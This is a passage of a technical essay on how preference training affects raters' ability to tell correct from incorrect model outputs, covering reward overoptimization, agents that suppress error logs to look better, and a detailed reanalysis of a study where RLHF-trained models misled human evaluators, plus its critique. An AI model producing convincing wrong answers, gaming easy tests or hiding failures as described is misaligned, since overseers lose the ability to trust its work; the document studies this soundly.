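| Incorrect outputs gain 0.5 | 80% | 49% | 0.87 | −0.41 |
| Threshold falls by 0.5 | 91% | 49% | 1.37 | −0.66 |
| Evidence spreads 1.57 times as widely | 70% | 37% | 0.87 | −0.10 |

More convincing errors and a lower threshold both raise false approvals to 49%. The two differ in hit rate, so an auditor who rechecks only the incorrect outputs could not tell them apart. More convincing errors and extra noise both reduce d′ to 0.87, but noise also lowers the hit rate and brings c closer to zero.

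Approval rates alone can't always show whether the outputs or the rater changed. If correct and incorrect outputs both look 0.5 better to the rater, the approval rates are exactly the same as if the rater's threshold had fallen by 0.5. Including old outputs as anchor items can separate these cases, because only a rater with a lower threshold will also approve more of the old outputs. Thresholds do move, for example because of what the rater has recently seen, but the rest of this argument assumes the rater doesn't change.

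### Reweighting by score

How far training moves each distribution depends on the optimization pressure. A simple mathematical model makes this relation exact. The model uses standard components, but it is an illustration, not a published result.

Each output y is either correct or incorrect and has a score a(y), the average evidence it would give the rater. The reward model reproduces these scores perfectly, and training finds the best compromise between a high score and the penalty for leaving the starting policy. Earlier, λ was the weight of that penalty in the training objective. From here on, λ is 1 divided by that weight, so a larger λ means stronger optimization pressure.

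This problem has exactly one solution, of which Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, include a short proof. The ideal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(λa) and rescales the results to add up to 1:

trained probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × exp(λ·a(y))

At λ = 1, an output that scores one point above another becomes 2.7 times as common relative to it.

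Let M₁(λ) be the average of exp(λa) over the starting policy's correct outputs, and M₀(λ) the same average over its incorrect ones. Before rescaling, training multiplies the total probability of correct outputs by M₁ and that of incorrect outputs by M₀. The odds of a correct output therefore change by the ratio of the two:

log-odds of correctness = starting log-odds + ln M₁(λ) − ln M₀(λ)

The slope of ln M₁(λ) is the average of a·exp(λa) divided by the average of exp(λa). That is the mean score of correct outputs after reweighting. The same goes for M₀ and the incorrect outputs, so

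d(log-odds) / dλ = mean score of correct outputs − mean score of incorrect outputs

with both means taken at the current pressure. More optimization raises the share of correct outputs only while raters still score correct outputs higher on average.

Differentiating again shows how this gap changes. The mean score of each kind of output rises at a rate equal to the variance of its scores, because a more varied group has more high scorers to select. The gap therefore changes at the rate

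variance of correct outputs' scores − variance of incorrect outputs' scores

Optimizing for approval closes the gap between correct and incorrect outputs, and eventually reverses it, if incorrect outputs vary more. If correct outputs vary more, training widens the gap and makes the rater's task easier.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a more general result that covers any trait of an output. Under weak optimization pressure, a yes-or-no trait becomes more common if outputs with it have a higher mean score than outputs without it. Under strong pressure, a few outputs with very high scores can reverse the direction of this change.

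The researchers tested the weak-pressure rule on agreement with users' false beliefs. For each prompt containing a mistaken suggestion, they generated 64 responses that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then drew N responses from a different model and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others, so the earlier difference in mean scores predicted the direction of change. The scores came from reward models rather than people.

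### A worked example

Suppose the starting policy is right half the time and scores are normally distributed. Correct outputs have a mean score of 1 and a variance of 0.25. Incorrect ones have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.75. The rater adds noise with a variance of 0.5 and approves whenever the evidence exceeds 0.5.

Reweighting a normal distribution by exp(λa) moves its mean up by λ times its variance and leaves the variance unchanged. The mean scores become 1 + 0.25λ for correct outputs and 0.75λ for incorrect ones, so

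gap = 1 − 0.5λ  and  log-odds of correctness = λ − 0.25λ²

With the rater's noise included, the evidence has a variance of 0.75 for correct outputs and 1.25 for incorrect ones. The sensitivity index for unequal variances, d_a, is the gap between the two means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. That root mean square is 1 here, so d_a equals the gap.

| Pressure λ | Outputs that are correct | Sensitivity d_a | Hit rate | False approval rate | All outputs approved | Rater's accuracy |
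|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 72% | 33% | 52% | 70% |
| 1 | 68% | 0.5 | 81% | 59% | 74% | 68% |
| 2 | 73% | 0 | 88% | 81% | 86% | 69% |
| 3 | 68% | −0.5 | 93% | 94% | 93% | 65% |
| 4 | 50% | −1.0 | 96% | 99% | 97% | 49% |

Training improves the policy until λ = 2, where 73% of its outputs are correct. Further optimization makes it worse, and at λ = 4 it is correct no more often than at the start. Approval rises throughout, from 52% at the start to 86% at λ = 2 and 97% at λ = 4, so a developer who tracks only the approval rate sees steady progress.

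The problem doesn't show up in the rater's accuracy either. Accuracy is 70% at the start and 69% at λ = 2, even though sensitivity falls from 1 to zero, because at λ = 2 the rater approves nearly everything and most of it is correct.

At zero sensitivity, comparing a correct output with an incorrect one gives no information about which is correct. Single verdicts still give a little. The rater approves 88% of correct outputs and 81% of incorrect ones, because the incorrect ones are more spread out and more of them fall below the threshold. The ordinary formulas for d′ and c, which assume equal variances, would give a d′ of 0.26 and show c falling from −0.07 to −1.02. That drop in c would make the rater appear far more lenient, even though the threshold is 0.5 in every row.

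These changes don't require extreme optimization. At λ = 2, the KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.9 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), roughly the same as from picking the best of five or six samples. At λ = 4, it is 4 nats, comparable to picking the best of about 150.

The outcome is different if both score variances are 0.5 and everything else stays the same. The gap remains 1 at every pressure, so sensitivity doesn't change. The share of correct outputs reaches 88% at λ = 2 and 98% at λ = 4. Both distributions shift upward while the threshold stays fixed, so c falls from 0 to −1 at λ = 2 and −2 at λ = 4. At λ = 4 the rater approves 93% of incorrect outputs, up from 31%. An auditor might conclude that the rater had stopped caring, even though training had gone well and very few incorrect outputs were left. If the original variances were swapped, so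 that correct outputs varied more, sensitivity would double by λ = 2 and 95% of outputs would be correct.

A developer could check for the dangerous case before training. If the ROC curve on z-axes has a slope s above 1, incorrect outputs vary more than correct ones. In the worked example, s starts at 1.29. The rater's noise adds equally to both variances and cancels from their difference, so the turning point is the initial gap divided by that difference, or 1 / (1.25 − 0.75) = 2. This forecast depends on the normal distribution holding among very high-scoring outputs, and a first batch contains few of them.

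### Goodhart's law and reward-model overoptimization

The worked example is a case of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In preference training, researchers use "overoptimization" to mean the stage when the score rises while quality falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the rater. The researchers trained other reward models, most of them far smaller, on its verdicts and then optimized policies against those. The large model's score, called the gold score, first rose and then fell, while the score under optimization went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, best-of-n selection produced a gold score of

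d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. This peaks at d = α/2β. For reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d) fitted better. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results and less overoptimization. A stronger KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

Random noise alone doesn't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if a score is the gold score plus independent normal noise, selecting for high scores partly selects for noise, but the gold score keeps rising. The equal-variance version of the worked example behaves the same way. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as one that varies more among incorrect outputs than among correct ones.

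*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers a geometric explanation. Changing a policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest may at first raise the true reward too. But the space of possible behaviour has boundaries, and after the policy reaches one, raising the proxy further may no longer raise the true reward.

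In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) conclude that, for a broad class of selection methods, quality changes direction at most once as pressure grows. The normal model fits this because its log-odds follow a parabola, which turns only once. Their theorem allows any bounded measure of quality, which seems too general. If quality is high at middling scores, low at high scores and high again at the very top, increasing pressure can make it rise, fall and rise again. A developer who has found one peak therefore should not assume that it is the only turning point.

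The newest measurement connects pressure to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. A divergence of K lets a policy do about as well as choosing the best of e^K samples, and the best of n normal draws lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. But M comparisons cover at most 2M outputs, so the labels cannot identify anything better than the best of those. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more pressure brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization.

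Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons to train reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They tested best-of-N selection and reweighting by exp(λ × score), the same operation as in the worked example. Peak gold scores closely followed √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. More data therefore raises the peak slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40%. The trend held even when noise reversed a third of the labels. The researchers leave tests with human preferences and full policy training to future work.

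In the experiments with simulated raters, the gold model both supplies the labels and defines true quality, so the simulated rater is always right, apart from any noise the researchers add. These studies measure what is lost between the rater and the reward model. The worked example has no such loss. Its decline comes entirely from the difference between the rater's impression and the truth. More comparisons would make a real reward model match the rater more closely, but they would not move the peak at λ = 2, because the example already assumes a perfect copy of the rater's scores.

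Real reward models don't reproduce raters' judgments faithfully, especially on outputs unlike those in their training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes overoptimization to the mismatch between those training outputs and what the policy later writes. A reward model of limited flexibility can't fit all outputs equally well, so it learns the best fit for the starting policy's outputs, which may be wrong for a later policy's even with unlimited labels. The paper's remedy is to refit the reward model during training, giving more weight to old comparisons between responses that the current policy is more likely to write. This needs no new labels and improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. However, it can't correct the raters' mistakes. If they approved convincing errors of the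 kind that the current policy now favours, refitting gives those verdicts more weight.

### Correct answers within reach and errors in the tail

Reweighting only changes how often the policy produces outputs that it could already produce. If p is the share of correct outputs, the rule for log-odds means that p changes at the rate

p(1 − p) × gap

which is close to zero when the policy is almost always wrong. In the worked example, the best pressure multiplies the odds of a correct output by 2.7. That takes a policy from 50% to 73%, but a policy that is right once in a thousand attempts would reach only 0.27%. On such problems, training mainly changes which incorrect outputs the rater sees. They are often also the problems that raters find hardest to judge. Actual training goes step by step and can reach outputs that the starting policy would practically never write, good or bad, so the formula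 is a better guide to moderate pressure than to long runs.

Harmful outputs may also be rare at the start. Dandapanthula and colleagues describe a policy with one good output, whose true value is 0, and several bad ones, whose true value is −1. A judge mistakenly scores each bad output higher than the good one by a margin γ. Suppose bad outputs make up 1% of samples at first and γ is 1. The judge's mean squared error on ordinary samples is only 0.04, but at a pressure of ln 99, or about 4.6, half of all outputs are bad. The judge favored bad outputs from the start, but they were too rare for anyone to notice.

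A correlation between score and quality does little to prevent optimization from favoring bad outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a case with two common outputs, of quality 0.9 and 0.6, and a rare one of quality 0.4 that starts with a probability of 2%. The score depends partly on quality and partly on a spurious feature on which the rare output does well. Higher scores go with higher quality at the start, but under strong optimization pressure the policy concentrates on the rare output, the worst of the three.

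Whether a KL penalty works also depends on the shape of the tail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers scores with heavy-tailed errors, where extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. The average of exp(λa) is then infinite at any positive pressure, and a policy can reach an enormous average score by rarely producing extreme outputs. It stays close to the starting policy, so the penalty is small, and true quality doesn't improve. Light-tailed or bounded scores avoid this. A rater's approval probability is bounded between 0 and 1, but the log-odds that reward models usually produce are unbounded.

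### Fresh labels during training

In the model, raters give their verdicts once, before training, but developers usually collect more as the policy changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labelling, reward modelling and policy training, with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of the raters. In the first round, policies that moved very far from their starting point ended up with negative gold scores, but in the fourth round their scores stayed positive. Improvement slowed after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained with every method the researchers tried.

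The best results came from keeping all earlier labels and restarting the policy from its original state each round. Policies that continued from an overoptimized version often failed to recover. The policies had only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may well differ for larger models.

Retraining the reward model can also make its errors worse. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that the policy's outputs determine what the reward model learns next. Ordinary training doesn't account for this influence and pushes the policy toward outputs the current reward model overrates. Retraining on those outputs can then reinforce the mistake, particularly when the reward model is too simple to represent true quality. They add a penalty for outputs likely to make the reward model overrate the policy, and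 report that it prevented collapse in simulations and with a small language model.

The data may explain why Gauthier and colleagues' results differ from Wolf and colleagues'. Gauthier and colleagues analyse a reward model fitted to the current policy's outputs, while Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping labels from every round.

Which outputs get the new labels matters as much as how many do. For an example in which bad outputs are rare, Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that labelling ordinary samples will usually miss most of the judge's errors unless a great many samples are labelled. They recommend labelling outputs from a policy already optimized against the current judge, with extra weight on the policy's less likely outputs. In experiments on clinical notes and on agreement with users, this made the policy exploit the judge's errors less, while the same procedure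 with ordinary samples did not. The frequency of audits may matter too. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), frequent audits with mild penalties improved quality as rated by a judge, while rare audits with severe penalties had little effect, even though the expected penalty was the same.

These remedies make the reward model agree more closely with the people or systems that supply the labels. If the same raters judge new outputs by the same impressions, their verdicts will produce the same scores a, and the peak in the worked example will not move. To move the peak, the new labels have to contain information the raters lacked, such as a specialist's findings or the results of running the code.

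### Raters who see only part of what happened

Sometimes a rater can't get the missing information by looking harder. An AI agent may browse websites or run commands while the rater sees only a summary. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which raters judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and an object instead of toward the object, because the two looked alike to the raters.

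Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally analyse RLHF when raters see only part of what happened, in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a rater forms a belief about what happened from each observation and prefers the observation with the higher expected value under that belief. RLHF treats these preferences as if the rater had seen everything, so with unlimited data it favours the policy whose work looks best to the rater.

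In one example, an agent has to install two pieces of software, and the rater reads a log. When the second installation fails, the log shows an error unless the agent added a command to suppress errors. An empty log could therefore mean that the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, an empty log looks better than an error message, and training favours suppressing errors. In signal detection terms, a hidden failure and a skipped installation produce the same evidence, so d′ between them is zero. The rater can only approve both or reject both, wherever they set the threshold.

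Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The trained policy looks better to the rater than the best possible policy would, and the rater overestimates its work by more. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating it. In the second example, successful installations leave no message by default. If the rater suspects that silence means the agent skipped the task, training can favor long, detailed logs that the rater would rather not read.

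The central theorem covers cases where a given course of events always produces the same observation. A policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look it. The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss will be.

Whether apparent value matches true value depends heavily on what the rater believes about the policy. If raters knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly, the two would coincide on average. Raters would then give an empty log little weight as soon as the agent began hiding errors. Real raters don't have this knowledge, and beliefs that were accurate for the first batch can be badly wrong by the tenth. Apparent and true value can also diverge when a rater has access to everything but no time to read it, which Casper and colleagues count as partial observation in effect.

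If developers knew what raters believed, they could account for those beliefs when learning from the raters' feedback. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of the installation tasks. Standard training never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three versions, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) explores a looser requirement, that the developer's model only be flexible enough to cover the rater's true beliefs.

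Even a perfect model of the rater may not be enough to determine the right values. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's choices show only an average value for the two cases. This feedback is consistent with a very high value for suppressing errors, and more feedback on the same log would not rule that out.

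## Whether raters lose sensitivity after training

To test whether raters lose sensitivity, researchers need human judgments and gold labels for a policy's outputs from before and after training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports both for reading questions and programming problems. After training, people approved more outputs and misjudged more of them, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. A later critique found serious faults in how the researchers trained the question-answering policies, which limits the conclusions that can be drawn about RLHF in general.

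### Two tasks and three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward, R\*, is the gold label, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that verdict, and the policy is trained only on this reward.

The researchers hypothesized that a policy optimized against a reward model would also get more wrong answers past people, because the reward model shares people's weaknesses. This is a stronger claim than the usual one about reward hacking, in which an output fools only the reward model and a person who reads it can still reject it. The researchers call the effect "U-Sophistry", with U for unintended, because they did not prompt the policy to mislead anyone or train it on examples of deception.

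The reading task came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. The researchers cut the four answer choices to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to pick one and argue for it. The starting policy was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to imitate existing answers and arguments.

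The researchers trained this policy in two runs. The first used a task-specific reward model fitted to people's verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier experiment. The second used a general reward model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and compare two models' answers.

The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic exercises averaging 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs a program on one input and checks the result, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. The starting model was DeepSeek-Coder, also with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on correct solutions.

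No large set of human verdicts existed for these programs, so Wen and colleagues first watched how people checked them. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests, meaning those that the starting policy's programs passed most often. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between evaluators, while true correctness had a correlation of only 0.49. The reward thus predicted people's approval better than it predicted correctness, which suits an experiment on optimizing for approval.

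### How people judged the outputs

For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They kept 35 after a trial of ten items each, dropping people with very low accuracy, particularly those who simply agreed with the model. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students with Python experience, dropping those who cheated or were careless. The raters they kept were probably less credulous than ordinary raters.

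Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-level scale from 0% to 100%. Only levels above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection.

In the reading task, evaluators earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 otherwise. In the programming task, a verdict given at full confidence earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, a verdict at 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and an unsure verdict earned $2. Neither scheme paid more for approving than for rejecting, so neither gave evaluators a reason to be lenient. The programming scheme did encourage them to overstate their confidence, since someone with even odds of being right could expect $5 for claiming full confidence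 and $3 for claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" verdicts, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence levels as probabilities. The incentive to overstate confidence also makes these levels a poor basis for an ROC curve.

For each task, evaluators judged outputs from both policies on 250 questions. The researchers chose 100 questions that both policies got right, 100 that both got wrong, and 50 that only one got right. They reweighted the verdicts to represent the full set of questions. Each evaluator saw a question only once, received questions at random, and did not know which policy had produced the output.

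With this design, a difference in verdicts between the two policies should come from the outputs. Between 40% and 60% of the outputs evaluators saw from each policy were correct, so they had no reason to become more lenient on the grounds that the trained policy was right more often. Tiredness or carelessness during the study should have affected verdicts on both policies.

### More approval and more mistakes

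Approval rose in all three runs. Wen and colleagues say correctness barely increased, but with the general reward it fell by 1.8 percentage points.

| Run | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

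The error rate covers all outputs, but the false approval rate covers only questions that both policies got wrong. This makes the before-and-after comparison fairer, because the questions are the same and only the outputs differ, but it leaves only about 100 questions per run. Each false approval rate has a standard error of about five points, so a rise of 18 to 24 points is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true rise could be roughly 14 points larger or smaller.

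Error rates rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible ones do not explain the result. The share whose error rates rose was 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, which had only ten evaluators. Paired tests across evaluators gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively.

Evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the trained policy. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both policies. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. They were also more confident in their mistakes. After the policy was trained, they more often approved wrong reading answers with 100% confidence and wrong programs with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that confidence was lower in programming because people who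 know how hard the problems are hesitate to call any program free of bugs.

### Separating lost sensitivity from leniency

Wen and colleagues conclude that RLHF weakened people's ability to evaluate outputs. A higher false approval rate alone can't establish this, because that rate also rises when c falls and d′ stays the same. Wen and colleagues did not report hit rates, d′ or c, so the estimates below are new calculations from their published figures.

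In z units, the false approval rate rose by 0.62 with the task-specific reward, 0.61 with the general reward and 0.48 in programming. If the hit rate stayed the same, d′ fell by these amounts and c fell by half as much. If the hit rate rose by the same amounts in z units, d′ did not change and c fell by the full amounts.

The other two columns of results can tell these cases apart. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, A the share that evaluators approve, and E the share that they misjudge. Approvals are either hits or false approvals, and errors are either misses or false approvals:

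A = pH + (1 − p)F

E = p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F

Subtracting the second equation from the first isolates H, and adding them isolates F:

H = (A − E + p) / 2p

F = (A + E − p) / 2(1 − p)

All three quantities have to describe the same set of outputs. The published false approval rates cover only the matched questions, so they may differ from the F in these formulas.

The changes in A, E and p show that almost all the additional approvals under the general reward went to wrong answers. Approval (A) rose by 9.4 points, rater error (E) rose by 7.4, and the share of correct outputs (p) fell by 1.8. The share of all outputs that are both correct and approved is pH, or (A − E + p)/2, so it rose by 0.1 points. The share that are incorrect and approved, (A + E − p)/2, rose by 9.3 points.

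For the other two runs, the same calculation requires an assumption about correctness. If correctness didn't change, approved correct programs fell by less than 0.1 percentage points as a share of all programs, while approved incorrect ones rose by 14.4 points. With the task-specific reward, approved correct answers fell by 4.8 points and approved incorrect ones rose by 10.8. A change of threshold moves both shares in the same direction, so it can't produce this pattern.

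Estimating d′ also requires values from before training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) put correctness in the original general-reward run at about 52% before training and 50% after, in their critique of the experiment, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They measured 35% correctness for the starting programming policy. The table uses these values, on the assumptions that correctness did not change in the other two runs and that the false approval rate before training was the same for all incorrect outputs as for the matched ones.

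| Run | Hit rate | False approval rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 55% → 46% | 41% → 64% | 0.36 → −0.44 | 0.05 → −0.12 |
| Reading, general reward | 65% → 67% | 47% → 64% | 0.46 → 0.09 | −0.15 → −0.40 |
| Programming | 66% → 65% | 30% → 52% | 0.94 → 0.35 | 0.07 → −0.22 |

Sensitivity and the criterion c both fell in every run. The programming results closely match what would happen if errors became more convincing while correct outputs and the rater stayed the same. Incorrect programs gained about 0.58 standard deviations in apparent quality, while correct ones gained nothing. With the general reward, incorrect answers gained 0.43 standard deviations and correct ones gained 0.07. If c alone had changed in that run, the hit rate would have risen from 65% to 79%.

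Raising or lowering the assumed starting false approval rate by ten points changes each estimated fall in d′ by less than 0.1. When half the outputs are correct, the hit rate minus the false approval rate (H − F) equals 1 − 2E whatever the overall approval rate, where E is the raters' error rate. The error rate therefore nearly determines sensitivity in the reading task. With the general reward, H − F shrank from about 18 points to 4.

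Sampling error is a bigger concern. Suppose the two policies differed in correctness on half of all reading questions. The 50 questions where only one policy was right would then carry as much weight as the other 200, and each error rate would have a standard error of about four points. The standard error of each fall in d′ would be close to 0.3. The fall of 0.36 with the general reward would then not be conclusive by itself, but the fall of 0.80 with the task-specific reward would be hard to attribute to chance. The three estimates also agree in direction.

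The negative d′ after task-specific training means that evaluators approved wrong answers more often than right ones. Their error rate of 58.5% was about two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. The exact figure is too uncertain to rely on, but the evaluators clearly had little ability left to tell that policy's right answers from its wrong ones within three minutes.

### How the outputs misled people

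Wen and colleagues also read the outputs alongside the evaluators' explanations. In the reading task, outputs from both policies contained made-up evidence. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators noticed. In one case after training, the output supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with a long quotation full of economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained policy's outputs also included real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which can mislead even a person who checks the quotation.

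The trained model's arguments also contradicted themselves less often, and their faults in reasoning were subtler. Before training, the model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, a mistake that a reader can catch without opening the passage. Evaluators had been using clumsiness as a sign of error, and training removed much of it without making the answers more accurate.

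Tests played a similar part in programming. Incorrect programs from the starting policy typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, incorrect programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though the policy had never seen them. The reward had favoured programs that pass simple tests, which were mostly what evaluators wrote.

This helps explain why the estimated hit rate didn't rise. Correct programs already pass any valid test, so training on test results can't raise their pass rate much, but it can greatly raise the pass rate of incorrect programs. When both kinds pass, evaluators can't use the test results to tell them apart and have to read the code.

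The code was also harder to read. The trained policy's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching. In one example, the starting policy's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and its separate checking function made the mistake easy to find. The trained policy's program passed 26.8% and was made up of tangled loops with no helper functions. The evaluator resorted to writing tests instead, and the program passed all of the evaluator's tests. Evaluators also liked to look for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained policy wrote less of it.

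An automated detector did no better than the raters. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise incorrect programs. The method had reached an area under the ROC curve of 99.3% (a d′ of about 3.5) on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, but it did little better than guessing on the policy trained for approval. Good performance on planted faults is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch faults that arise from optimization.

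### Training on correct answers

If imperfections in the training reward caused the problem, training on true correctness should reduce it. Wen and colleagues tested this by using R\* as the training reward and having people judge the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose in both tasks, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False approvals rose much less than in the main runs.

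In the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. But in the reading task, the reward covered only the choice of answer, so training did nothing to improve the arguments. People found them unconvincing and often chose "unsure", which counted as rejection. A higher c could therefore explain much of the reading result. Training on the truth improved the policy's answers but not the evidence given to the rater, so a person who has to approve the answers before using them would lose some of the benefit.

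The researchers take the gain in correctness as a sign that their reinforcement learning code worked. But a run on R\* doesn't use a reward model, so it can't reveal a fault in the data given to the reward models.

### The missing story

Chandna and colleagues found a fault in the experiment's code when they tried to build on it. During training, both reward models for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story the question was about. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

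The policy lacked information too, because the code cut its input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage, to save space. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough to determine the answer, and it classified about 86–88% of them as insufficient. The trained policy therefore had little chance of becoming more accurate, and persuasion was almost the only way it could raise its reward.

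The critics reran the general-reward training on the original code, without the human study, and got a similar result, with reward rising and accuracy falling somewhat. They also noticed that the policies had mostly been picking one letter rather than answering the questions. The starting policy chose answer B 88.5% of the time, and their trained versions gave the same letter about 98% of the time. Such a policy is right half the time, regardless of the story, when the correct answers are split evenly between the two letters.

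They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. The story was too long for Llama 2's context window, so they switched to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of afterwards. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The reweighting model predicts both results, because a reward model without the story has little basis for scoring correct answers higher.

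In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but again withheld the full story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story clearly accounts for most of the improvement. But the run did not show reward hacking, which they defined as accuracy falling as reward rises. Their summary attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information. This run doesn't support that, because the information was still missing. The new model or the new prompts must also have mattered, and the researchers did not test the two changes separately.

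The programming run had milder faults. It cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense code, which could account for some of the lost readability. The limit is a less convincing explanation for programs that pass an evaluator's tests and fail the rest, because the training reward covered only two easy tests.

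The critics did not retrain with the task-specific reward, run a corrected version of the programming experiment, or have people judge any outputs. They expect the task-specific run to have the same problem, because the researchers never gave that reward model the story, even when they first fitted it.

Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. The first author added that the people whose verdicts trained the task-specific model had not seen the full text of the story either. The critics answer that those people had other help, including a tool that verified quotations, and that the paper mentions none of these choices.

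### What the experiment still establishes

The dispute is about how the policies came to write as they did, so it doesn't affect the human measurements. Evaluators had the full passage, did not know which policy they were judging and had money at stake, yet they still made more mistakes on the trained policies' outputs. Optimizing against a reward that can't check correctness can produce errors that people miss even with access to the evidence. The estimated loss of sensitivity is also a result about people, so the dispute doesn't affect it either, though its size remains uncertain.

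The claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect is much weaker than it first appeared. It is realistic that a rater would lack time to check a long document, and a reward model fitted to that rater's verdicts may well favour confident arguments. But a policy that can't see the document it must answer questions about is a poor model of a system anyone would want to deploy. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback, but they think the reported effects are probably much larger than a sound training setup would produce.

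The programming task is the better evidence for the original claim. Most of its problem descriptions were complete, and the reward was incomplete in much the same way as the evaluators' own checks. But the reward was still artificial, based on two tests rather than a model fitted to people's preferences.

The critics' corrected run also does not show that raters would keep their sensitivity. Its accuracy was 72%, and nobody measured how often people would approve the 28% of answers that were wrong. A policy can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to spot, as in the worked example of reweighting.

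Using the estimates for the general-reward run, people approved about 56% of answers before training, and 40% of the approved answers were wrong. After training, they approved 65%, and 48% of those were wrong. If people had the same hit and false approval rates after the corrected training, with its 72% accuracy, they would approve 66% of answers, and 27% of those would be wrong. Users would then be better off than before training, even though the people checking the answers could hardly distinguish right from wrong. The developer would have a problem in the next round, because those people's verdicts would add almost no information about correctness.

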